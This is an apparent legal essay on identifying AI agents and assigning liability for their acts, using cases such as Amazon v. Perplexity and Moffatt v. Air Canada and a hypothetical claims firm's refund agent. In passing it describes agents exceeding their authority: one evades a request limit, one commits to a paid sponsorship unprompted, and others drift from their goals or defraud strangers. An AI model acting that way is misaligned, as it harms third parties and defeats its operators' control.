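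### Issuing and checking an identifier

When a company hosts an agent for its customers, it can issue the ID itself, because it knows which customer started which instance. It does not have to publish the customer's name. Chan and colleagues suggest that a user's identity may belong in an ID only in high-stakes settings, and that perhaps only public authorities should be able to see it. For agents inside large organisations, *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that each have a designated human owner who is accountable for it, and that records of its actions reveal any tampering.

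*Who is the 'I' in AI?* favors identifiers that anyone can generate cryptographically without a central issuer, which avoids dependence on one company. However, a claimant can't trace a self-made identifier to anyone unless somebody has recorded who made it.

A website that receives an ID has to decide whether to believe it. Programs on the web commonly identify themselves with a user-agent string, a line of text that might name a browser. Any program can send any string, so the string doesn't prove which program sent it. Chan and colleagues point out that an attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent.

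Ordinary web encryption protects an ID in transit, and digital signatures make forgery impractical. The issuer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Anyone can use the published key to check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can create one. To stop a thief from reusing a genuine ID, the signature also has to cover the agent's specific request.

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies this method to web traffic. The company behind an agent publishes its key at a known web address. The agent signs each request, and the signature covers the name of the website and an expiry time. The website fetches the key, checks the signature, and can reject a request that has expired or was meant for another site. Software does all of this, so it is practical even for 40,000 requests. But the signature proves only that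 the sender had the key, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that thieves could steal IDs.

### Signed delegation

A signature from an agent's provider may not be enough, because the provider may have thousands of customers and the retailer needs to know which one the agent was working for. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the disclosure problem. They observe that computer scientists usually model an agent and its user but leave out the third party who deals with the agent and needs to know who is behind it.

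In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme that builds on the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The scheme uses three tokens, which are small signed files. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third, the delegation token, records that this user has authorised this agent to do certain things for a certain time. A website checks that the tokens match and that the request is within the limits.

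The claims firm's delegation token might allow its agent to file 500 refund requests a day with the retailer until the end of the month. The retailer's server could then refuse the 501st request each day. If it accepted all 40,000, the tokens would prove that the agent had exceeded its authority and that the retailer could have noticed. Both facts could matter in court, and an ordinary server log would not establish either one.

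In November 2025 *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to know whether these schemes would work at scale, given their cost, the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems and the risk of circumvention. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, started an initiative on AI agent standards and sought comments on a paper about agent identity and authorisation. A Senate bill introduced that July would direct NIST to identify open protocols for these purposes or develop them where none exist, which suggests that the work was far from finished. In Europe, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but as Chan and colleagues point out, they may still not know which one.

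### Amazon v. Perplexity

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an American appeals court came close to deciding whether an AI agent must identify itself. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example with a user-agent string, and allow them only on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to send a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

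In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accused the company of persistently refusing to operate transparently. Amazon also objected that Perplexity was disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user inherits the user's permissions.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a trial court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court set the order aside on 4 August.

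The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the assistant was a tool, much as DeMott had classed earlier programs as instruments. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

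*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage in which the judges expressly leave open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions. A footnote preserves Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. The court therefore did not decide that agents may conceal what they are. A contract can still create a duty to declare an agent, but only for people who have agreed to it.

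The decision may leave Comet's users exposed, because if they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon may have a claim against its own customers. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds that courts may start to examine how much a provider helps its users. No court has yet decided how much help would make the provider the legally relevant actor.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying more on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The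 court's August reasoning depended on how Comet is built, so evidence that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly would weaken it considerably.

Amazon had also just blocked Muse, a Meta assistant, complaining among other things that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. A company with Amazon's resources can evidently detect some undeclared agents, but a small retailer may not be able to.

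### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, would give agents access to large platforms in exchange for registration. Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It went to the Senate's commerce committee. Its main purpose is to promote competition. A summary of the draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act*, says that start-ups making agents will be able to compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms.

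A company that supplies consumers with agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and certify that it complies with the bill's duties. The FTC could remove a company that did not comply. Large platforms would have to let registered agents do what the user could do, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Davis Wright Tremaine compares this to a separate door for agents, where a platform can check their credentials and turn away malicious ones. The firm notes that the bill does not address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Comet's does, so it might not resolve Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

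The bill would require an agent's provider to follow the user's instructions, protect the user's data, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, and keep records that others can audit. These duties resemble those a human agent owes to a principal. Because they are owed to the user, they are of limited help to a stranger whom the agent harms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation.

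The retailer in the refund example would gain little from the bill. It is too small to be a platform the bill covers, so the claims firm's agent could probably reach the retailer's website without registering. If the agent's provider were registered anyway, the retailer might be able to subpoena the audit records.

### Objections to identification

People often have good reasons to act online without giving their names, and an ID on everything a person's agent does could create a detailed record of that person's life. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that IDs could also help attackers target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues respond with selective disclosure. A website might see only a code, as a passer-by sees a car's number plate, while the issuer would reveal the name to an authority entitled to it. Users would have less protection from the issuer than from websites,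 because the issuer would hold their names and could expose them in a data breach. Under such a scheme, the operator in the Matplotlib case could have remained anonymous to the public, while a judge could still have obtained the operator's name.

Criminals will not label their agents, or will use stolen labels. The usual reply is that labels let websites treat unlabelled traffic with more suspicion. Chan and colleagues cite HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, which became normal without central enforcement because browsers and search engines promoted it. The parallel is incomplete because HTTPS helps a website win its visitors' trust, while a fraudster has nothing to gain from an honest ID. But careless operators also do damage, and many of them have no reason to hide. The claims firm, for example, has to identify itself to someone to get its refunds.

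Openly released models are a harder problem, because anyone can run one at home with no provider to issue an ID or keep records. Shambaugh points out that safety measures at the large AI companies don't affect such models. It may be possible to check the agent where it acts instead of where it runs. An agent on a home computer still needs an account to submit code on GitHub, and GitHub could require a delegation token to open one. That would not help a website that admits anonymous visitors. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that requiring IDs is harder for anyone who deals with other visitors as well as agents. The retailer could demand a token with each refund request, but it could hardly demand one from everyone who looks at its home page.

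Identification also gives large platforms more power, because a website that can recognise an agent can exclude it. Amazon complains that agents like Muse bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, which is more a commercial grievance than a safety concern. Warner's bill would limit the largest platforms' power by giving registered agents a right of access. But the FTC and the certification bodies would decide which agents qualify, and the cost of compliance would burden small companies most, though the bill is supposed to help them.

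### A presumption against unidentified agents

Chan and colleagues suggest that services such as payment systems let unidentified agents in but limit how fast they can act. Suppose the retailer accepts no more than 100 refund requests an hour from any unidentified source. The 40,000 requests would then take 400 hours, or almost 17 days, instead of ten minutes. The website would stay up, and the staff would have time to notice the false requests. The firm could get around the limit by sending the requests from 400 internet addresses, which would cut the time to an hour. Bidder's Edge used a similar method against eBay.

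Legislators could add a legal presumption that applies only after harm has occurred. Under one version, a court would presume that whoever held the account or rented the server was the agent's operator, unless that person proved otherwise. Several American states have a similar rule for cars, which treats proof of ownership as initial evidence that the driver was acting for the owner. The presumption is reasonable because an account holder is usually best able to explain who was using the account.

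A stronger version would presume that the operator of an agent without an identifier had been careless. This would give firms a reason to adopt identifiers without forcing every user to do so in advance. But it is harder to justify, because a firm can run an agent carefully without an identifier, and the missing identifier did not make the 800 requests false. Neither version would help a victim who can trace the agent only to a stolen card or a deleted server.

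Even a perfect identifier shows only whose agent it was. Suppose each of the 40,000 requests carried a valid signature and a delegation token from the claims firm. The firm could not deny that the agent was its own. If 40 firms had overloaded the website together, the tokens would show how many requests each had sent. The claims firm could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, that the fault was in the model, or that it had no duty to protect the retailer from a purely financial loss.

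## Treating the agent's acts as the operator's own

Suppose the retailer has proved that all 40,000 requests came from the claims firm's agent. The firm can still reply that nobody who works there wrote or approved the 800 false ones. The retailer has two possible answers. One is direct attribution, which treats the agent as a tool, so the firm counts as having filed whatever the agent files. The other is vicarious liability, which treats the agent like an employee and makes the firm pay for the agent's wrongdoing.

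Under direct attribution, the requests count as the firm's own, but the retailer must still show that the firm acted wrongfully, for example by being careless. Vicarious liability doesn't depend on how careful the firm was, but it requires that someone else committed a wrong, and the only candidate may be a piece of software.

### The agent as a tool

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

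In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

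Moffatt's win also depended on Rivers's finding that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The retailer in the refund example could use his reasoning on attribution but not on duty, because it is not the claims firm's customer. The decision is also a weak precedent, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada neither explained its argument nor gave any information about how the chatbot worked.

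A German court has since applied direct attribution to a much larger system. In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI summary that began by stating that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. On 28 May, in LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

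German law distinguishes between direct and indirect "interferers" with another's rights. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a search engine that only lists links is an indirect interferer, liable only once somebody has notified it of a manifest infringement. The Munich judges classed Google as a direct interferer. The summary had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first article it cited did not mention the publisher. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

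The judges also pointed out that the publisher could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the false claims. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* calls this the most consequential passage in the judgment. The point also applies to agents, because when software composes a falsehood out of accurate sources, the company running it may be the only available defendant. The judges rejected Google's argument that sensible users know to check AI answers, because a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the listener could have looked it up.

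The publisher won an order to stop, which German law grants without proof of fault. It would generally have had to prove intent or negligence to win damages, so the judgment doesn't establish that Google must pay for every false summary. The judges also left open whether Google's duty to check a summary begins only when someone complains, since the publisher had already complained.

Vetrugno, who sees German courts converging, goes too far when he concludes that companies must now answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public. One of the decisions he counts, from Frankfurt, accepted liability only in principle, and PPC Land reports that the claimant lost because the summary was not false. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of 1 June that went the other way. In that case, which concerned trade marks and unfair competition,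 the judges reasoned that users understand such summaries as drawn from other people's websites. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google was preparing to appeal against the Munich ruling, and Germany's highest civil court may take up a similar case from Hamm.

Even the Berlin reasoning would be of little help to the claims firm. Its agent files requests on the firm's behalf and for the firm's profit, and the retailer has no reason to read them as a summary of what others have written.

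California has put part of direct attribution into a statute. AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute's definition of AI covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it includes agents (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

This approach is certainly simple. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* bars a firm from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it creates no new liability, so the retailer would still need to prove a tort. Defendants also remain free to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A firm may therefore try arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, which is close to the excuse the statute removes.

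Volume weakens that second argument. Suppose an error affects one request in 10,000, independently of the others. A clerk who handles 40 requests in a day has about a 0.4% chance of making the error that day, and the clerk's employer could fairly call it a surprise. An agent that handles 40,000 requests has about a 98% chance of making it at least once.

### Whose knowledge counts

Some torts depend on what the defendant knew. Deceit, which means lying to someone who then relies on the lie and suffers a loss, requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Deceit matters to the retailer because a victim can recover purely financial losses, which negligence law often excludes. But if the agent is a tool, it has no knowledge, so a court has to look at what a person knew.

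Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a computer program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut its system off from outside prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin in 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake that B2C2 must have known about.

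B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. Four of the five judges therefore considered what its programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the trades. B2C2 won because he had included the extreme price as a safeguard in case market data ran short, not to exploit anyone's mistake. The fifth, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

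The majority's approach is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote a rule that produces the false requests. An employee of the claims firm typed an instruction, the system provider's engineers wrote other instructions, and the developer trained the model. Perhaps none of them knew that any particular claim was false. Lord Mance's approach suits agents better, since it starts from what the software did. But it would hold the firm responsible for what a reasonable person would have noticed, which brings deceit close to negligence.

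The agent's speed makes it even harder to establish that anyone knew the filings were false. A clerk who learns at noon that the customer list is wrong but keeps filing after lunch is lying from then on. The agent finishes in ten minutes, before anyone at the firm has had a chance to learn of the error.

The retailer may have a stronger case if it argues recklessness. A firm that sends out 40,000 statements of fact with no idea whether they are true has a weaker defense than a clerk who believes each claim he files. If the firm has measured its agent's error rate, it also knows before it starts that about 800 requests will be false, though not which ones. Courts have rarely had to decide whether knowing an error rate counts as knowing that a particular statement is false.

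### The agent as an employee

For vicarious liability, a court first decides whether the worker was an employee or an independent contractor. Under the usual test, the worker is an employee if the company has the right to control how the work is done. If the company specifies only the result, the worker is a contractor, and the company is generally not liable for the contractor's torts.

An AI agent fits the first description better. The claims firm can rewrite its instructions, restrict its tools, read its records and stop it at any point, which is more control than it has over any clerk. The test is whether the firm has the right to control the agent, so the description can still fit even though the firm may not use those powers and can't predict every step the agent takes. Employers often leave skilled staff to choose their own methods too.

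The next test is whether the act was within the scope of employment. Under the Restatement of Agency, as quoted by Ramakrishnan, an act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In 1834 an English judge described such an employee as "going on a frolic of his own". The employer remains liable for a minor deviation, or "detour".

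All 40,000 requests easily pass this test, because the agent was carrying out a single instruction to claim refunds. The false requests are in scope too, just as a clerk's badly completed forms would be. The requests would probably still pass if the agent had disobeyed an instruction. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, despite his employer's written orders never to obstruct another. The employer was still liable, because the driver was using its bus to win it passengers.

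A frolic is harder to define for software than for a driver on a private outing, who has a purpose of his own. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that, while shopping for party supplies, begins an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. He thinks a court would have to strain the doctrine to bring that fraud within the scope of the job. If he is right, the victim has no claim against anybody under this doctrine, because an agent cannot be sued in the operator's place as a human employee on a frolic could be.

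Vicarious liability also requires a court to decide how many employees there were. Ramakrishnan describes a user who reveals suicidal thoughts to one of a company's chatbots and, a week later, asks a different one for information that could help her act on them. If each chatbot counts as a separate employee, the second did nothing careless, because it lacked what she had told the first. The company would escape liability that it would have faced if it had offered only one chatbot. The same problem would arise if one copy of the claims firm's agent found that the retailer had already paid a refund and another copy then requested the same refund.

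Direct attribution is stronger in the outage case. If 1,000 clerks had overloaded the website with honest requests, no clerk would have committed a tort, so the firm could not be vicariously liable. The retailer would have to base its claim on the firm's own decision to send all the requests at once. If the agent is a tool, all 40,000 requests are the firm's acts, and a court can consider their combined effect without adding up the conduct of separate workers.

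### When the agent is a company

Courts have already applied agency law to very large numbers of acts by companies working as agents. Dish Network, an American satellite television provider, sold subscriptions through independent retailers, some of which called people on the national do-not-call list. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that, under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a seller can be vicariously liable for such calls if it controlled the caller, led people to believe that the caller had its authority, or ratified the calls, for instance by knowingly accepting the benefit.

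A jury in North Carolina applied these principles to more than 51,000 calls by a retailer that sold Dish's service. The contract described the retailer as an independent contractor, but the jury found that it had acted as Dish's agent. The award came to about $61 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 2019. Dish had the power to control how the retailer sold its service and had known about the unlawful calls for years.

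The claims firm therefore could not escape liability by hiring another company to run the agent if it kept control over how that company worked. It might also be liable through ratification. A firm that discovers which refunds were false and keeps its fees has adopted the false requests, no matter who sent them.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, the plaintiff relies on agency law to sue the software's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent, and so directly liable under federal discrimination law, because employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting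 applicants.

In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. It objected to the possible size of the group, but she did not accept that alleged discrimination should be harder to challenge because it is widespread. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the software discriminates.

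The agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, not its software, so the case is consistent with DeMott's view that a program cannot be an agent in law. But it suggests that a supplier takes on responsibility when its customers delegate a decision to it rather than just use its tool. A system provider that decided for the claims firm which refunds to pursue would be in a similar position, although *Mobley* depends on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents.

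### The standard for a machine's mistake

Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' torts, but not every mistake is a tort. A clerk who takes reasonable care but misreads a smudged receipt has not committed a tort, so the firm is not liable. Ramakrishnan's main objection to vicarious liability for AI is that courts have no good way to decide whether a machine acted with reasonable care.

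He thinks intentional wrongs are the easier case. If an agent hires a hitman, a court can say the agent did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and he sees no conceptual bar to saying that software that pursues goals has intentions in the relevant sense. Negligence is harder because a model may produce an answer without any process of weighing risks that a judge could examine and call unreasonable.

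Several scholars would instead compare the agent's error rate with that of humans, so a diagnostic model would be negligent if it made more mistakes than competent doctors. Ramakrishnan replies that once most doctors use the model, its error rate and theirs are the same, and it can never be negligent. He adds that a general-purpose agent may do jobs for which no human comparison exists, and gives the example of a household assistant that malfunctions and burns down the house.

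The refund example shows another weakness in this method. If competent clerks also make errors in 2% of requests, the agent is not negligent and the firm owes nothing for the 800 false requests. If competent clerks make errors in only 1%, the agent has made 400 more errors than it should have, but nobody can say which 400. If one retailer received all 800 false requests, a court could still award it half the loss. But if they went to 800 different retailers, each would have an even chance of having received an error that a careful clerk would also have made, so none could prove its case on the usual standard of more likely than not.

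In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions, and that a law which looked for intentions would let the people who use them escape liability. They propose objective standards instead. The law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. In each case the duty falls on the people and organisations behind the program, who should not owe less care because they replaced a human agent with software.

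This avoids having to look for a state of mind, and the last point is hard to dispute. A court would have to apply the presumption carefully, though, because it is foreseeable that some of 40,000 requests will be false. If the court presumed an intention to make every foreseeable false statement, it would treat misread receipts as lies, even though an honest clerk who misread the same receipts would not be liable for deceit. A duty of reasonable care avoids that result, but then the court is judging the firm's conduct, and the comparison with an employee adds little.

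Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence, but he concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly certified a company's accounts, and a lender who relied on them lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants owed the lender no duty of care in negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that, under existing doctrine, a developer whose model defrauds a stranger would likewise owe the stranger no duty, though almost everyone would think the stranger deserved a remedy. Vicarious liability for the model's "fraud" would provide one, because the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss does not protect a fraudster's employer.

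For the retailer, the outcome would then depend on why the requests were false. If the agent invented purchases because such requests got paid, a court could treat that as fraud and make the firm liable for the $40,000. If the agent misread dates, nobody committed fraud, and vicarious liability adds nothing to a negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would rather widen the duty of care, partly because negligence can also apply to a careless testing firm or data supplier, which nobody would call the agent's employer.

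### An agent with no assets

An AI agent cannot be sued, but under American law that does not necessarily prevent its operator from being vicariously liable. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a woman was injured by her husband's careless driving while he was at work. The law of the time barred her from suing her husband, but New York's highest court let her sue his employer. Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, reasoned that the driving was still wrongful even though the driver was immune. A court could apply the same reasoning to an agent that has no legal personality, but only if it was willing to call the agent's act a wrong. Cardozo could assume the driving was a wrong because the driver was a person who owed duties.

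The agent's lack of money makes little difference to victims in ordinary cases, because they seldom collect from employees anyway. It matters when the operator is insolvent, because a victim of a bankrupt firm could at least try to recover something from a clerk who had committed a tort. The operator also can't reclaim damages from an agent, whereas an employer can in principle reclaim them from the employee at fault, although employers rarely do so. After paying the retailer, the claims firm could seek reimbursement only from its system provider or the model developer, and its contracts with them may exclude the claim.

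Courts also lose a witness when an agent replaces a clerk. A clerk facing personal liability has a reason to explain who told him to cut corners, and his account can be tested under cross-examination. An agent can generate an explanation on request, but it may not match the process that produced the act, and a penalty for perjury doesn't deter the agent. Courts therefore have to rely on the records that the firm and its suppliers keep.

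### Sorting cases by the interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would use those records to decide whether to treat an agent as a tool or an employee. Yao sorts interactions by who did the planning. Some people control an AI system step by step, as they would a calculator, and ordinary product law applies if the system is defective. Others collaborate with it, either by setting a goal and leaving the method to the agent or by carrying out what the AI recommends, as when lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Finally, an agent may drift, replacing the goal it was given with one that nobody approved.

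Yao's main example of the first type of collaboration is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. A court would check the log for a human goal, a chain of steps linking that goal to the harmful act, whether the agent's permissions covered the act, and whether the act crossed a high-risk threshold without confirmation. The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, so this was not drift. But he had chosen only the goal, so Yao thinks he resembles a client who hires an independent contractor. Liability should tend to fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without asking.

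The method usefully focuses on the particular step that did the harm and allows for one incident to pass through several stages. Yao also proposes counting missing or selective logs against the party that controlled the logging, which would discourage companies from keeping poor records.

The comparison with independent contractors is less convincing. The claims firm gave one broad instruction and left the rest to the agent, so on Yao's test it would look like a contractor's client and might escape liability for the agent's methods. A firm that had told its agent exactly how to check each receipt would look like an employer. The rule would therefore reward vague instructions, and giving one takes an operator far less work than supervising 40,000 results. The ordinary rule protects clients because a contractor runs its own business and can pay for its own torts, neither of which is true of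 an agent. Yao does allow for holding the "deployer" liable, which could include the firm if it chose the agent's permissions.

Yao's treatment of drift has a similar problem. Under this approach, once the agent goes on a "computational frolic", the user's liability ends and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design. That gives the victim a defendant, which the ordinary frolic rule would not. But it frees an operator who left an agent running for days without checking on it from liability, unless the victim can prove separate negligence.

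Desai and Riedl doubt that courts should apply agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of the ways agents go wrong, such as exceeding their authority or serving a conflicting interest, so that developers can design against them. Penalties and incentives restrain human agents, but engineers can build limits into software. One place to do so is the application programming interface (API), through which one program sends requests to another, because a program can do only what the interface accepts. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to respect duties such as loyalty to the user.

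Such limits could prevent much of the harm in the refund example, because an interface that rejects requests without a valid order number will reject 40,000 of them as reliably as one. But the retailer, who is the victim, would have to build and pay for this protection against other people's agents. An agent's loyalty to its user also does not protect a stranger when the user profits from the harm. Design can reduce the number of claims, but courts still need a rule for the rest.

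### Acts beyond the operator's authority

An operator may admit authorising the task but deny authorising the quantity. Desai and Riedl quote Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, who worries that an agent told to order from Domino's might order a thousand pizzas. The customer would have a good argument in contract law, because an instruction to order dinner does not reasonably extend to a thousand pizzas, and a shop that receives such an order from a small flat ought to check with the customer before filling it.

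Tort law gives less weight to the number. The pizza shop chose to deal with the agent and could have checked, but a stranger who is harmed usually had no such choice. Courts ask whether the act was of the kind the employer assigned. The factors in an older version of the Restatement of Agency include how far the employee departed from the normal method and whether the employer supplied the instrument that did the harm. A thousandfold increase in volume might count as a departure from the normal method. But the firm supplied the instrument that made the volume possible, so the second factor counts against the firm.

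The firm's position depends heavily on what it told the agent to do. If the firm told the agent to pursue every customer's refund and it had 40,000 customers, the agent did as it was told. If the firm set a limit of 500 requests a day and the agent got around it, *Limpus* suggests that the firm would still be liable to the retailer, because the agent was doing the firm's work for the firm's profit. The broken limit would help the firm in a claim against its system provider. It might also reduce what the retailer recovers, if the retailer could see the limit and ignored it.

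Requests sent by a hijacker are the clearest exception. If a criminal takes over the agent and has 40,000 refunds paid into his own account, the requests serve none of the firm's purposes, and the firm is in the position of someone whose van has been stolen. It would be liable only for its own carelessness, for example in guarding its passwords. A jump from 40 requests to 40,000 would be evidence that someone else may be in control.

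An operator who knows what its agent did and stays silent can also be treated as having approved it. A firm that sees the day's total of 40,000 requests and lets the agent run again the next morning can hardly claim that it wanted fewer. The operator in the Matplotlib case, who left his agent running after the attack on Shambaugh, would find it just as hard to disown the attack.

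## The care an operator owes when one instruction causes thousands of acts

Vicarious liability requires a court to find a wrong in what the agent did. Negligence avoids that difficulty because it concerns what people at the claims firm did or failed to do. Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal is liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising a human agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

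The retailer has to show that a reasonable firm would have taken some further precaution, that the precaution would have prevented the loss, and that negligence law covers this type of loss.

### The Hand formula at two volumes

Judge Hand set out his formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. The question was whether the owner should have kept someone on board. With B for the burden of the precaution, P for the probability of the harm and L for the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is negligent if:

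B < P × L

Few precautions work perfectly, so in practice the right-hand side is the expected loss the precaution would prevent. Each refund request carries an expected loss of $1 (2% of $50). Suppose a daily check costs $2,000 and halves the number of false requests.

| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 40 | 40,000 |
| Expected loss without the check | $40 | $40,000 |
| Loss the check prevents | $20 | $20,000 |
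| Cost of the check | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Is it negligent to skip the check? | No | Yes |

The check pays for itself at 4,000 requests a day. The firm can then apply the same formula to the remaining loss. If it can buy more checks at the same price, and each halves the loss that remains, the second saves $10,000 a day, the third $5,000 and the fourth $2,500. A fifth would save $1,250, less than it costs, so a reasonable firm could stop at four.

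After four checks, the agent would file about 50 false requests a day, an error rate of 0.125%. The clerk's employer may accept an error rate of 2%. Both the employer and the agent's operator must take reasonable care, but the operator must achieve far greater accuracy to do so. A firm therefore does not show reasonable care by proving that its agent is as accurate as a clerk.

The outage is an easier case. The firm could have changed a setting, at almost no cost, to spread the requests over an eight-hour day instead of ten minutes. Even if the chance of crashing the website was only 1%, the expected loss was $600.

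Courts rarely have figures as neat as these. A jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless by imagining what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), the jury weighs how likely an injury was, how severe it might be and what precautions were available. Most American courts demand more care as either the likelihood or the severity rises. At machine scale, an operator that has never measured its agent's error rate will struggle to show that it considered either factor.

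The firm also cannot rely on what other operators do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand found tug owners at fault for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### What the operator could foresee

A firm is not careless for failing to guard against something no reasonable person would have anticipated. Volume makes rare errors easier to anticipate. If an error occurs with probability p in each request, independently of the others, the chance that it appears at least once in n requests is:

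1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A clerk who files 40 requests a day has a 0.4% chance of making a one-in-10,000 error that day, while an agent that files 40,000 has about a 98% chance. Over a year of 250 working days, the clerk files 10,000 requests, and the clerk's chance of making the error rises to 63%. The agent files ten million, so even a one-in-a-million error is almost certain to occur.

The calculation has limits. If a shared fault affects every request, a larger run increases the loss but not the chance of the fault. A firm may also know that some rare error will occur without knowing what it will be. How precisely the firm must have foreseen the harm then becomes a legal question.

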